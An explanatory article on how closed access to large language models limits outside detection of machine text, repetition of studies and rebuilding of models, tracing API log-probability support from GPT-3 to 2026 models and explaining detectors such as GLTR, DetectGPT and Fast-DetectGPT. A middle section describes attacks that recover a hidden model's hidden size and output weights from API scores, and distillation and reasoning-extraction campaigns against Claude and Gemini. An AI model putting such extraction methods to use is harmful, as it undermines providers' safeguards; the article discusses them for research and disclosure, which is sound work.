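# How restricted access to large language models affects outside detection and replication

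## What a closed model keeps from outsiders

A large language model is a computer program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run, inspect and alter the model. Since 2020, the developers of most of the strongest models have kept the weights private and sold access instead. Customers send text and get text back, either in a chat window or through an API, an interface that lets outside software use the hosted model.

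A model offered on these terms is called a closed model. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are familiar examples. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

The difference matters most to outsiders who want to check something, such as a teacher checking whether a model wrote an essay, a scientist rerunning a colleague's experiment, or another laboratory trying to rebuild the model. Each needs something different from the developer because of how these models perform their calculations.

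### Next-token probabilities and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard definition of a language model and describes a chat product as a larger system that contains one.

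After the first three words of "The soup is cold," a model might give "hot" a probability of 0.30, "good" 0.20, "cold" 0.10 and "ready" 0.08, with the remaining 0.32 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. (These numbers are invented.) The software draws one token at random in these proportions, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the next position. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of text.

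Developers and users usually adjust the draw. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, define the common settings:

- Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number *t* before they become probabilities. At *t* = 0.5, "hot" goes from three times as likely as "cold" to nine times.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales them. With *k* = 2, "hot" rises to 0.6 and "good" to 0.4, and "cold" can't occur.
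- Top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens that together reach a probability of *p*. With *p* = 0.6, "hot", "good" and "cold" stay in.

The same model can also score a finished text. In that case the software draws nothing and simply looks up the probability of each token that the text contains. The probability of the whole is the product of the parts:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

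A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability. Researchers add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities because the product of many small numbers soon becomes unmanageably small.

| Token | Probability, given what comes before | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| soup | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| is | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| cold | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| . | 0.5 | −0.69 |
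| Whole sentence | 0.0000005 | −14.51 |

The average is −2.90 per token. Many papers report the same information as perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average. Here the perplexity is about 18, roughly as if the model were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens at each step.

The sampling method affects how probable generated text is under the model that produced it. Holtzman and colleagues had a mid-sized GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web documents, then measured the probability the model assigned to its continuations. Text from top-k sampling, or from a search for the most likely continuation, was more probable than human text, while text sampled from the unadjusted probabilities was less probable. Top-p sampling could come close to the human level if they tuned *p*. Someone trying to detect generated text therefore wants the log-probabilities and, ideally, the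 sampling settings.

Getting the log-probabilities of an essay requires scoring access, which lets users see the probability a model assigns to text they supply, not only to text it has just generated. Sampling is a poor substitute because a token as likely as "soup" turns up about once in a thousand draws. Even a rough estimate for that one word takes many thousands of draws, and the full sentence would appear about once in two million attempts. Asking the model how likely it finds a text doesn't help either, because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, the figure it writes is not guaranteed to match the probability it computes.

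### What a developer can release

A developer who has trained a model holds a number of separate things, and can publish some while keeping others:

- samples, the text that the model writes
- probabilities, either for the tokens it has just written or for any text a user supplies
- the weights
- internal states, the intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and output, which anyone holding the weights can record
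- the training data
- the code, both for running the model and for training it, with settings such as the batch size
- checkpoints from the course of training

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the components of an AI system into access to the model itself, material for analysing risks and material for replication. Solaiman acknowledges that these groups overlap. For example, training data falls under risk analysis but is also needed to rebuild the same model.

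The paper is better known for its six-level scale, from fully closed to fully open. Its examples date from 2018 to 2022 and reflect how each developer first released the system.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only what the developer chooses to show | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system, or larger versions, over time | GPT-2 |
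| Hosted | Input and output on the developer's own site or app | ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes with further training on their own data | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components | BigScience's BLOOM |

Closed models that the public can use fall under the hosted and API levels, and open-weight models under the downloadable level. The staged level fits the list a little awkwardly because it describes a timetable. On any given date in 2019, each size of GPT-2 was either available for download or not. Solaiman also treats who gets access as a separate choice. A developer can offer an API or downloads to everyone or only to vetted applicants, though anyone who receives a file can pass it on.

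A model's place on the scale does not determine who can use it. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even at reduced numerical precision. That hardware costs about $200,000, not including servers. Using the same model through a hosting provider cost $5 per million input tokens. A small university department may therefore be able to use an open-weight model of that size only through an API, as it would a closed model.

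### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Two releases by OpenAI set the pattern for what followed. The company announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published a paper, sampling code and the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to concern about malicious uses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results. It hoped that withholding the material would initially limit who did so and allow time for discussion.

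The rest came out in steps, which Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, set out in a timeline. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected the labels.)

| Date in 2019 | Model released | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper |
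| May | 355 million | Outputs of all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

A developer can release a model's outputs while withholding the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in May. It published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and sampling setting, with and without top-k, including samples from the two sizes it had not yet released. For the next six months, outsiders could study the largest model's output and train a classifier on it, but only members of the four universities and institutes with special access could compute the probability the model gave to a text of their own. The November release let anyone do this, and OpenAI gave easier detection of GPT-2's output as its purpose. It also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that readers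 found text from the largest model only slightly more credible than text from the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale).

OpenAI, by contrast, did not release the weights of GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described the model in eight sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper disclosed a good deal by later standards, including the number of layers in each size and the mix of the training data. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the mix, and pages linked from Reddit made up 22%. The rest came from Wikipedia and two sets of books, named only as Books1 and Books2.

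On 11 June 2020 the company opened an API to the model family as a private beta. Customers had to apply, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the model before it could go live. An academic programme existed, but it began with what the company called a very limited number of researchers. In its launch post OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the models:

1. Selling access helps to pay for the company's research, safety and policy work.
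2. The models are so large, and so expensive to run, that few organisations other than big companies could use them if they had the weights.
3. An API makes it easier to respond to misuse, since OpenAI can cut off a customer but cannot recall a published model.

These reasons don't support secrecy equally. The cost of running a model is a good reason to offer a hosted service, but a company can offer one and publish the weights too. The commercial and misuse reasons both favour withholding the weights, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each counted. For GPT-2, OpenAI had given only the misuse reason. Its commercial interest had grown by September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

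### Detecting, repeating and rebuilding

Much of the argument over closed models runs together three tasks that need different things.

Detecting a model's text means deciding whether a particular model, the source model, generated a given passage. The most direct evidence is the log-probabilities that the source model assigns to the passage, and getting them requires the weights or scoring access. A large set of the model's samples also helps, because a classifier can learn from them. Training data and checkpoints matter little for detection.

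Repeating a study means putting the same questions to the same model and seeing whether the result holds. The model must still be available and unchanged, and some studies also require access to its probabilities or internal states. Access to a hosted model doesn't guarantee any of this. In the launch post for its API, OpenAI presented constant upgrades as a benefit to users. Upgrades may well benefit users, but they don't help researchers trying to repeat an earlier measurement. The original GPT-3 models are no longer in service, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that nobody can now replicate the research done on them.

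Rebuilding a model means training a new one that behaves like the original. This depends on the training data, code, settings and money for computing, and the weights alone are not enough. Outsiders can manage without some of these. By August 2019, when the largest version of GPT-2 was still unreleased, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had "replicated" the model.

The word "replicate" thus has two meanings. Solaiman and colleagues use it in 2019 for students who trained their own GPT-2, while Michaelov and colleagues use it for running an experiment again. A developer could make either possible without the other. Stable access to an old version would let people repeat studies but not rebuild the model, and a complete training recipe without the weights would do roughly the reverse.

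### How to read a detector's results

A detector gives each text a score, higher for text that looks more machine-written. Researchers usually summarize a detector's quality with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores above a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

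Suppose four machine texts score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four human texts score 7, 5, 2 and 1. Pairing each machine text with each human text gives 16 pairs. The machine text scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

However, the user of the detector has to pick a threshold before accusing anyone. If every text above 5.5 counts as machine-written, the detector catches three of the four machine texts but also flags the human text that scored 7. Wrongly labelling a human text as machine-written is called a false positive, and the false positive rate here is one in four. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false positive, but the detector then misses half the machine texts, and the AUROC is 0.81 in both cases.

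A detector's accusations are less reliable when machine text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and has a false positive rate of 5%. If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 90 machine essays and 45 human-written ones, so a third of its accusations are wrong. If a model wrote only 10 of the 1,000, it flags 9 machine essays and about 50 human-written ones, so about 85% are wrong.

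OpenAI recognized this problem in August 2019, when it estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99% and that existing methods were in the low to mid 90s. A detector with a high AUROC may still fall short of that standard, because AUROC averages over all pairs of human and machine texts, so a few human texts with very high scores barely lower it.

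## Which probabilities the APIs report, and why they report fewer

An API that offers "log-probabilities" may offer any of four things. Take the soup example again, with "hot" at 0.30, "good" at 0.20, "cold" at 0.10, "ready" at 0.08 and 0.32 left over. An API could report (as logarithms):

- the probability of the token the model wrote. If the draw produced "good", the user sees 0.20.
- the few likeliest alternatives. A user who asks for three sees "hot", "good" and "cold" with their probabilities.
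- the probability of text the user supplies, which is scoring access. The user submits "The soup is purple" and sees how likely "purple" was, along with the words before it.
- the full distribution, with one number for every token in the vocabulary.

The probability of each token a model writes gives a rough measure of the model's confidence. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes using these probabilities to judge how far to trust answers that a model drew from retrieved documents. They can't be used to assess text that someone else wrote.

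If an API lists alternative tokens, one request can show how a model answering a multiple-choice question divides its probability among A, B, C and D. Sampling would take hundreds of requests. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the listed probabilities to estimate those of the unlisted tokens in several ways. The simplest assumes that each further token's probability is a constant fraction of the one before. In the soup example, the fourth token has a probability of 0.08 and the unlisted tokens share 0.32, so the fraction is 0.32 / (0.08 + 0.32) = 0.8. The fifth token then gets 0.064, the sixth 0.051 and so on, and the probabilities of all the unlisted tokens add up to 0.32.

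This gives the sizes of the missing probabilities but not which tokens they belong to. The sizes are enough to estimate the distribution's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. They can't show how likely "purple" was, and Bao and colleagues still relied on an API that reported the probability of each token in the passage they were testing.

Scoring access fills that gap, and researchers use it for many purposes besides detection. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether the model assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it would never generate either word. The full distribution provides both probabilities and the exact entropy, but it also reveals more about the model than other forms of access do.

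Users can't easily score a text they supply from a list of alternatives. A token with a probability of 0.001 will often fall outside the top 20, and then the user learns only that it was less likely than the twentieth token. Chat APIs also treat a submitted essay as a message to answer, so they return probabilities for the reply rather than the essay.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Customers of the GPT-3 API of 2020 sent some text, and the model continued it. An option called "echo" let customers also get log-probabilities for the text they had sent. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, showed its users only text.

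OpenAI's chat API initially returned only text as well. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two settings added on 15 December 2023, one for the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and one for the most likely alternatives. These restored only part of what GPT-3's customers had. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the chat API, defines the first setting as covering output tokens, so customers could not use it to get log-probabilities for an essay they submitted.

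In a footnote, Bao and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 among the models whose completions APIs returned the probabilities of input tokens. They used this feature with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to get probabilities for supplied passages without generating new text. Michaelov and colleagues, writing in March 2026, knew of no closed model that had provided probabilities for user-chosen tokens, or full distributions, since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a 2021 model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The footnote shows that this is too strong for user-chosen tokens.

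In 2024, researchers could therefore still score text with a leading closed model, at least through Azure. They still could not get full distributions, so Bao and colleagues worked from the top five probabilities and estimated the rest. Bao and colleagues also could not score text with every closed model, because some developers offered no completions API. For instance, they used OpenAI's models to score passages written by Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5.

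The next reduction came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate working, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and a contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reported that no reasoning model since then had offered log-probabilities. Older non-reasoning models still offered them, and in another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, accepted a request for 20 alternatives.

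With GPT-5, OpenAI made reasoning part of its main product line in August 2025. A request to a GPT-5 model could now return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A developer who had been using log-probabilities to check answers lost them when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

GPT-5.1 followed in November 2025 with a setting that turned reasoning off, called "none". Some log-probabilities came back with it, although OpenAI had not listed them among the new features. In spring 2026, users compared what they were getting in a thread called *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. One of them tried several models and found this:

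| Model | Written token only | One alternative | Two or more alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Works | Works | Works up to five |
| GPT-5.2 | Works | Works | Server error |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Works | Works | Server error |
| GPT-5.4 | Works | Works | Server error |

Even the successful requests depended on the right combination of settings. If a request asked for alternatives but didn't ask the API to include log-probabilities in its reply, the API returned a normal answer without probabilities.

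The failures look more like a fault than a policy, because OpenAI's API has specific messages for requests it does not allow, and these users received a general server error. Results also changed while the thread was running. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini, and the user who started the thread had been getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 until a few days before. Only a handful of users ran these trials, but they show that a study could lose its measurements without any announcement.

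### What the latest models report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model does not support log-probabilities or let customers set the temperature or top-p. Astra has no "none" setting for reasoning, so customers can't turn reasoning off to get log-probabilities.

Some of the cheaper models in the family do have that setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide from autumn 2026, says developers must remove all log-probability settings from their requests unless reasoning is at "none". This implies the settings work when reasoning is off, though the guide doesn't say how many alternatives each model returns.

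Anthropic lets developers send Claude requests written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability settings as "Ignored", so a request that uses them goes through but returns no probabilities. Anthropic's main API had no log-probability setting in 2025.

Whether Google provides log-probabilities depends on the route developers use to access its models. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the developer Jiri_Podivin found that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for them sent in OpenAI's format, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that this route did not yet support them. Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, did offer them in 2025, both for the tokens the model wrote and for alternative tokens, as Dong (2025) explained in the developer guide *Unlock Gemini's Reasoning*. Both sources concern models older than Gemini 4, so they don't establish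 what Google's newest model reports.

| Model and route | Written tokens | Alternatives | Supplied text | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, 17 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No | OpenAI, autumn 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | With reasoning off | No | OpenAI, autumn 2026 |
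| Claude, in OpenAI's format | No | No | No | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, in OpenAI's format | No | No | No | Jiri_Podivin, undated |
| Gemini, on Vertex AI | Yes | Yes | No | Dong, 2025 |

OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 without mentioning log-probabilities. Before that release, its most capable model, Astra, reported none, and the models that still reported some did so only with reasoning turned off, a setting customers would avoid for difficult work. A researcher can therefore measure GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, but may learn little about how it behaves with reasoning on, and even less about Astra.

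Michaelov and colleagues note that some services hosting open-weight models, including one from Hugging Face, return log-probabilities, and anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can compute all four kinds of output.

### What outputs reveal about a model

One reason to report fewer probabilities is that they carry information about the model that produced them. Before it picks a token, a language model condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

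A model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden state. Babbage, one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, had about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 2,048 numbers in its hidden state. It computed every token's score from those 2,048 numbers, which left a pattern in the scores that an outsider could find.

A toy model with a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four words shows how. Suppose the score for "hot" is the first number and the score for "good" is the second. "Cold" gets their sum, and "ready" gets the first minus the second. Three prompts might give:

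| Prompt | Hidden state | hot | good | cold | ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the four scores in each row. But row C is exactly twice row A minus row B, and the same would be true of any further prompt: its scores would always be some mixture of rows A and B. Two rows are enough to build all the others, so the hidden state must contain two numbers. Mathematicians call this count the rank of the table. For Babbage, new rows would keep adding something until there were 2,048 of them, and after that they would add nothing. (Log-probabilities differ from raw scores by one constant per prompt, which changes the count by at most one.)

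The argument needs scores for the whole vocabulary, but commercial APIs reported only a few. In March 2024, two groups showed that a customer could reconstruct the missing scores from many requests, so the limit gave less protection than it seemed to. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the hidden sizes of two OpenAI models, Ada (1,024) and Babbage (2,048). For less than $20, they also recovered the table of weights that turns each model's hidden state into scores, up to a change of coordinates. They measured the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but did not publish it.

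*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimates that GPT-3.5 Turbo has a hidden size of about 4,096. Open models with that hidden size usually have around 7 billion parameters, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could have many more if it uses only some of them for each token.

Neither group came close to copying a model, because the table is only the last of many layers and the hidden size is a single design choice. A competitor might still want to know the hidden size, and OpenAI had published the dimensions of GPT-3 but not of its successors.

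Finlayson and colleagues also noted that the pattern in a model's scores works as a signature, which customers could use to check whether a provider had quietly changed the model behind an API. A provider that blocks the leak also prevents customers from making this check.

Leakage is a documented reason for restricting what customers can do with an API. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. But leakage does not explain why log-probabilities later disappeared from OpenAI's strongest models. The company still offered 20 alternatives on GPT-4.1 nano more than a year after both papers came out, so it evidently thought it could limit the leak without removing the feature.

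### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI also sells distillation as a service. Its changelog records the October 2024 launch of a platform on which customers could train its cheaper models on the outputs of its larger ones. Developers object when a competitor distills their models without permission, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

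A student model learns more from a teacher model's probabilities than from its text. If the teacher continues "The soup is" with "good", the student learns only that "good" is a possible next word. The full distribution would also show that "hot" is 1.5 times as likely as "good", that "cold" is half as likely as "good", and that almost every other word is unlikely. To learn as much from text alone, the student would need thousands of the teacher's continuations of the same sentence. A list of 20 alternatives with their probabilities provides more information than the text alone but less than the full distribution.

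The companies have become more outspoken about distillation since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. That month OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. It repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee.

In the same month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also said it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for distillation.

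These reports come from the companies themselves, and all three have a commercial interest in the subject. They document that the companies worry about distillation, but it is an inference that this worry led them to withhold log-probabilities. Anthropic's case is a reason to be careful with that inference. Claude's API did not report log-probabilities, so whoever ran those user accounts was working from text. Withholding log-probabilities makes distillation less efficient, but a competitor willing to collect 16 million replies can evidently do without them.

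The closest thing to a stated motive for reporting fewer probabilities is OpenAI's explanation for hiding a different output, the raw reasoning of o1-preview. When OpenAI introduced the model in 2024, it said in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it would not show users this reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one factor. It might well hide probabilities for the same reason, but it has not said so.

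### Reasons the companies have not stated

In its error message, OpenAI attributes the restriction to reasoning models but does not explain the difficulty. A plausible technical explanation is that a reasoning model's answer depends on the hidden reasoning before it, which varies from one run to the next.

Suppose that a model faces a yes-or-no question, and that half of its runs reason their way to "yes" and half to "no". By the time it writes the answer, it has made up its mind and gives the word it is about to write a probability of 0.99. An API that reported this figure would make the model look almost certain every time, although it is really split down the middle. The meaningful probability is an average over all the workings the model might have produced:

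P(answer) = Σ P(working) × P(answer | working)

Nobody can compute this sum exactly because there are too many possible workings. Scoring access would have the same problem, because an essay has no single probability under a reasoning model unless one also knows the working that led to it.

OpenAI's current rule fits this explanation, since customers of its smaller GPT-6 models must turn reasoning off to get log-probabilities. Some of the history fits less well. According to a contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the chat version of GPT-5 returned no log-probabilities even though it did not reason. A company could also report the figures despite the technical problem, with a warning about what they mean.

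Forum users have suggested other motives, though these remain guesses. The same contributor believed OpenAI was already altering the probabilities it reported, to hide the special tokens that structure a conversation, and had probably given up on the feature. Another, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, thought log-probabilities exposed things OpenAI would rather keep quiet, such as its models' growing tendency to give different results for identical requests. Michaelov and colleagues agree that the figures APIs return are not fully repeatable, and add that how they are calculated is not transparent.

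## Detecting text with the source model's own probabilities

Detection is easiest when investigators know which model to suspect and can get that model's probability for any text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls this the white-box setting, although the setting doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Even then, a high probability doesn't show that the model wrote the text. "Thank you for your help" is likely under almost any model, and people write it all the time. The useful quantity is how much more likely the text is to come from the model than from a human writer:

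Λ(x) = P_model(x) / P_human(x)

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic result in statistics to show that, at a given false positive rate, no test catches more machine text than one based on the ratio of two probabilities: that the model would write the text, and that a person would. Access to the source model supplies only the first probability, and nobody can compute the second because there is no formula for how likely a person is to write a given essay.

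The detectors in this section are zero-shot, meaning they need no training on labelled examples. They all start from the source model's probabilities, and they differ mainly in what they use in place of the probability that a human would write the same text, which is unknown.

### Average log-probability

The simplest detector averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in a passage and flags the passage if the average is above a threshold:

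L(x) = (1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

For the sentence "The soup is cold." in the earlier table, L is −2.90. This detector has no estimate of how likely a person would be to write the same text, so it tends to confuse predictable writing with machine writing and may well score a person's cover letter higher than a model's poem.

Mitchell and colleagues used news articles to test detection based on the source model's own probabilities. They gave five models the first 30 tokens of real articles, had the models continue the text, and compared the results with the originals. The AUROC was 0.86 for the largest GPT-2 and 0.77 for GPT-NeoX, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters.

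### Token rank and GLTR

A token's rank is its place in the model's list of candidates, from most to least probable. After "The soup is", "hot" has rank 1, "good" rank 2 and "cold" rank 3. A rank detector averages the ranks across a passage or, more often, averages their logarithms so that one very unusual word doesn't dominate the result. In the same news tests, average log-rank scored 0.89 for GPT-2 and 0.81 for GPT-NeoX, slightly better than average log-probability.

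*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that shows a human reader how highly a model ranks each word in a text. It colours a word green if it is among the model's 10 most likely choices, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. A passage from GPT-2 came out almost entirely green and yellow, while a *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had many more red and purple words. The sampling method helps explain the difference, because a model limited to its 40 most likely tokens can never write a word that is red or purple by its own ranking.

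Gehrmann and colleagues compared 150 generated articles with 150 human-written ones. Two-thirds of the generated articles came from the largest GPT-2, and the rest from a system that the *Washington Post* used for local sports and election reports. A classifier that used only the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one based on average probability and 0.63 for one based on which words appeared. The public version of the tool ran on the smallest GPT-2, a close relative of the source model.

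The colours also helped people. In a test with 35 students, accuracy rose from 54% without the display to 72% with it. Every student did the uncoloured round first and had a short tutorial before the coloured one, so practice may account for some of the gain.

GLTR also shows the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction at each word, but entropy is a poor detector on its own. Gehrmann and colleagues expected generated text to have lower entropy. Mitchell and colleagues more often found that it had higher entropy, though the direction varied by genre. Machine-written news had slightly higher entropy than human news, while machine-written stories had lower entropy than human stories.

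### DetectGPT

Mitchell and colleagues found a better substitute for the human half: other ways of writing the same passage. A rewrite keeps the subject and style, so comparing the original with its rewrites largely cancels out how predictable the topic is. Their method, DetectGPT, has five steps:

1. Hide two-word stretches of the passage at random until about 15% of the words are missing.
2. Have T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text, complete the passage. Repeat this to get about 100 slightly different versions.
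3. Get the source model's log-probability for the original and for every version.
4. Subtract the average log-probability of the rewritten versions from that of the original, and divide by the standard deviation of the rewritten versions' log-probabilities.
5. Flag the passage if the result is above a threshold.

Before the division, the score is

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × Σ log p(x̃ᵢ)

where x̃₁ to x̃ₖ are the rewritten versions. Mitchell and colleagues predicted that d would be clearly positive for text the model wrote, because almost any change would replace the model's preferred wording with something it finds less likely. Changes to human text should raise the probability about as often as they lower it, leaving d near zero.

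The score measures curvature, or how sharply the log-probability bends around the passage. Texts can be pictured as points in a landscape, where nearby points have similar meanings and height is log-probability. Suppose a machine text has a height of −100 and the rewrites on either side of it are at −104. The standard estimate of curvature adds the heights on the two sides and subtracts twice the height in the middle, which gives −104 − 104 + 200 = −8. Negative curvature means that the text sits on a peak. The drop from the original to the average rewrite is 4, half the size of the curvature. For a human text at −100 on a slope, with rewrites at −97 and −103, both the curvature and the drop are zero.

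Real passages can change in many directions. Averaging over random steps estimates the curvature in all of them together:

d(x) ≈ −½ × tr(H)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability, and its trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature in every direction. The derivation assumes that steps in opposite directions are equally likely, which is only roughly true of T5's rewrites. The rewrites also have to read naturally, since replacing words at random would lower the probability of any text. Consistent with this, Mitchell and colleagues found that detection improved with larger versions of T5 and was poor with random words.

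On news, DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.99 for text from GPT-2 to 0.95 for text from GPT-NeoX, on which the best earlier method scored 0.81. The gains were smaller on other kinds of text. DetectGPT scored only 0.79 on Wikipedia-style text from GPT-NeoX, and log-rank did slightly better on that model's stories (0.95 against 0.93). All five models tested were small by today's standards, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

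Mitchell and colleagues also tested DetectGPT on GPT-3, a harder case that they had to run through OpenAI's API. At the time, the API could score supplied text, so the method worked, with an AUROC of 0.84 on news, 0.87 on stories and 0.84 on answers to biomedical questions. Average log-probability got 0.76, 0.88 and 0.64. Scoring a hundred rewrites of every passage cost money, so they used 150 examples per type of text instead of 500. They had to leave out rank, log-rank and entropy because the API didn't provide the full distribution. They noted that most public APIs could score text but that ChatGPT was an exception. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore use DetectGPT with ChatGPT's own probabilities.

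### Fast-DetectGPT

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewritten passages with alternatives to single tokens. At each position their method keeps the preceding text as it is and considers every token the model could have written next. It then works out what log-probability a token drawn by the model would have on average, and how much that figure would vary:

μ = Σⱼ μⱼ, where μⱼ = Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

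σ² = Σⱼ ( Σᵥ p(v) [log p(v)]² − μⱼ² )

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

In these formulas, j runs over the positions in the passage, v runs over the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability of token v at position j. The score is how many standard deviations more probable the passage is than the model's own draws are on average.

Take a passage of 20 tokens in which the model always has the same three choices, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (Real distributions change at every position.) A machine text picks the likeliest token most of the time, and a human text is more varied:

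| Token's probability | Log-probability | Times in machine text | Times in human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.51 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 1 | 5 |
| Log-probability of whole text | | −14.09 | −24.03 |

The average log probability at each position is 0.6 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.1 × (−2.30), or about −0.898. Over 20 positions, μ is about −17.96. The variance is about 0.315 per position and 6.31 in total, so σ is about 2.51. The machine text scores (−14.09 + 17.96) / 2.51, or about 1.5. The human text scores (−24.03 + 17.96) / 2.51, or about −2.4.

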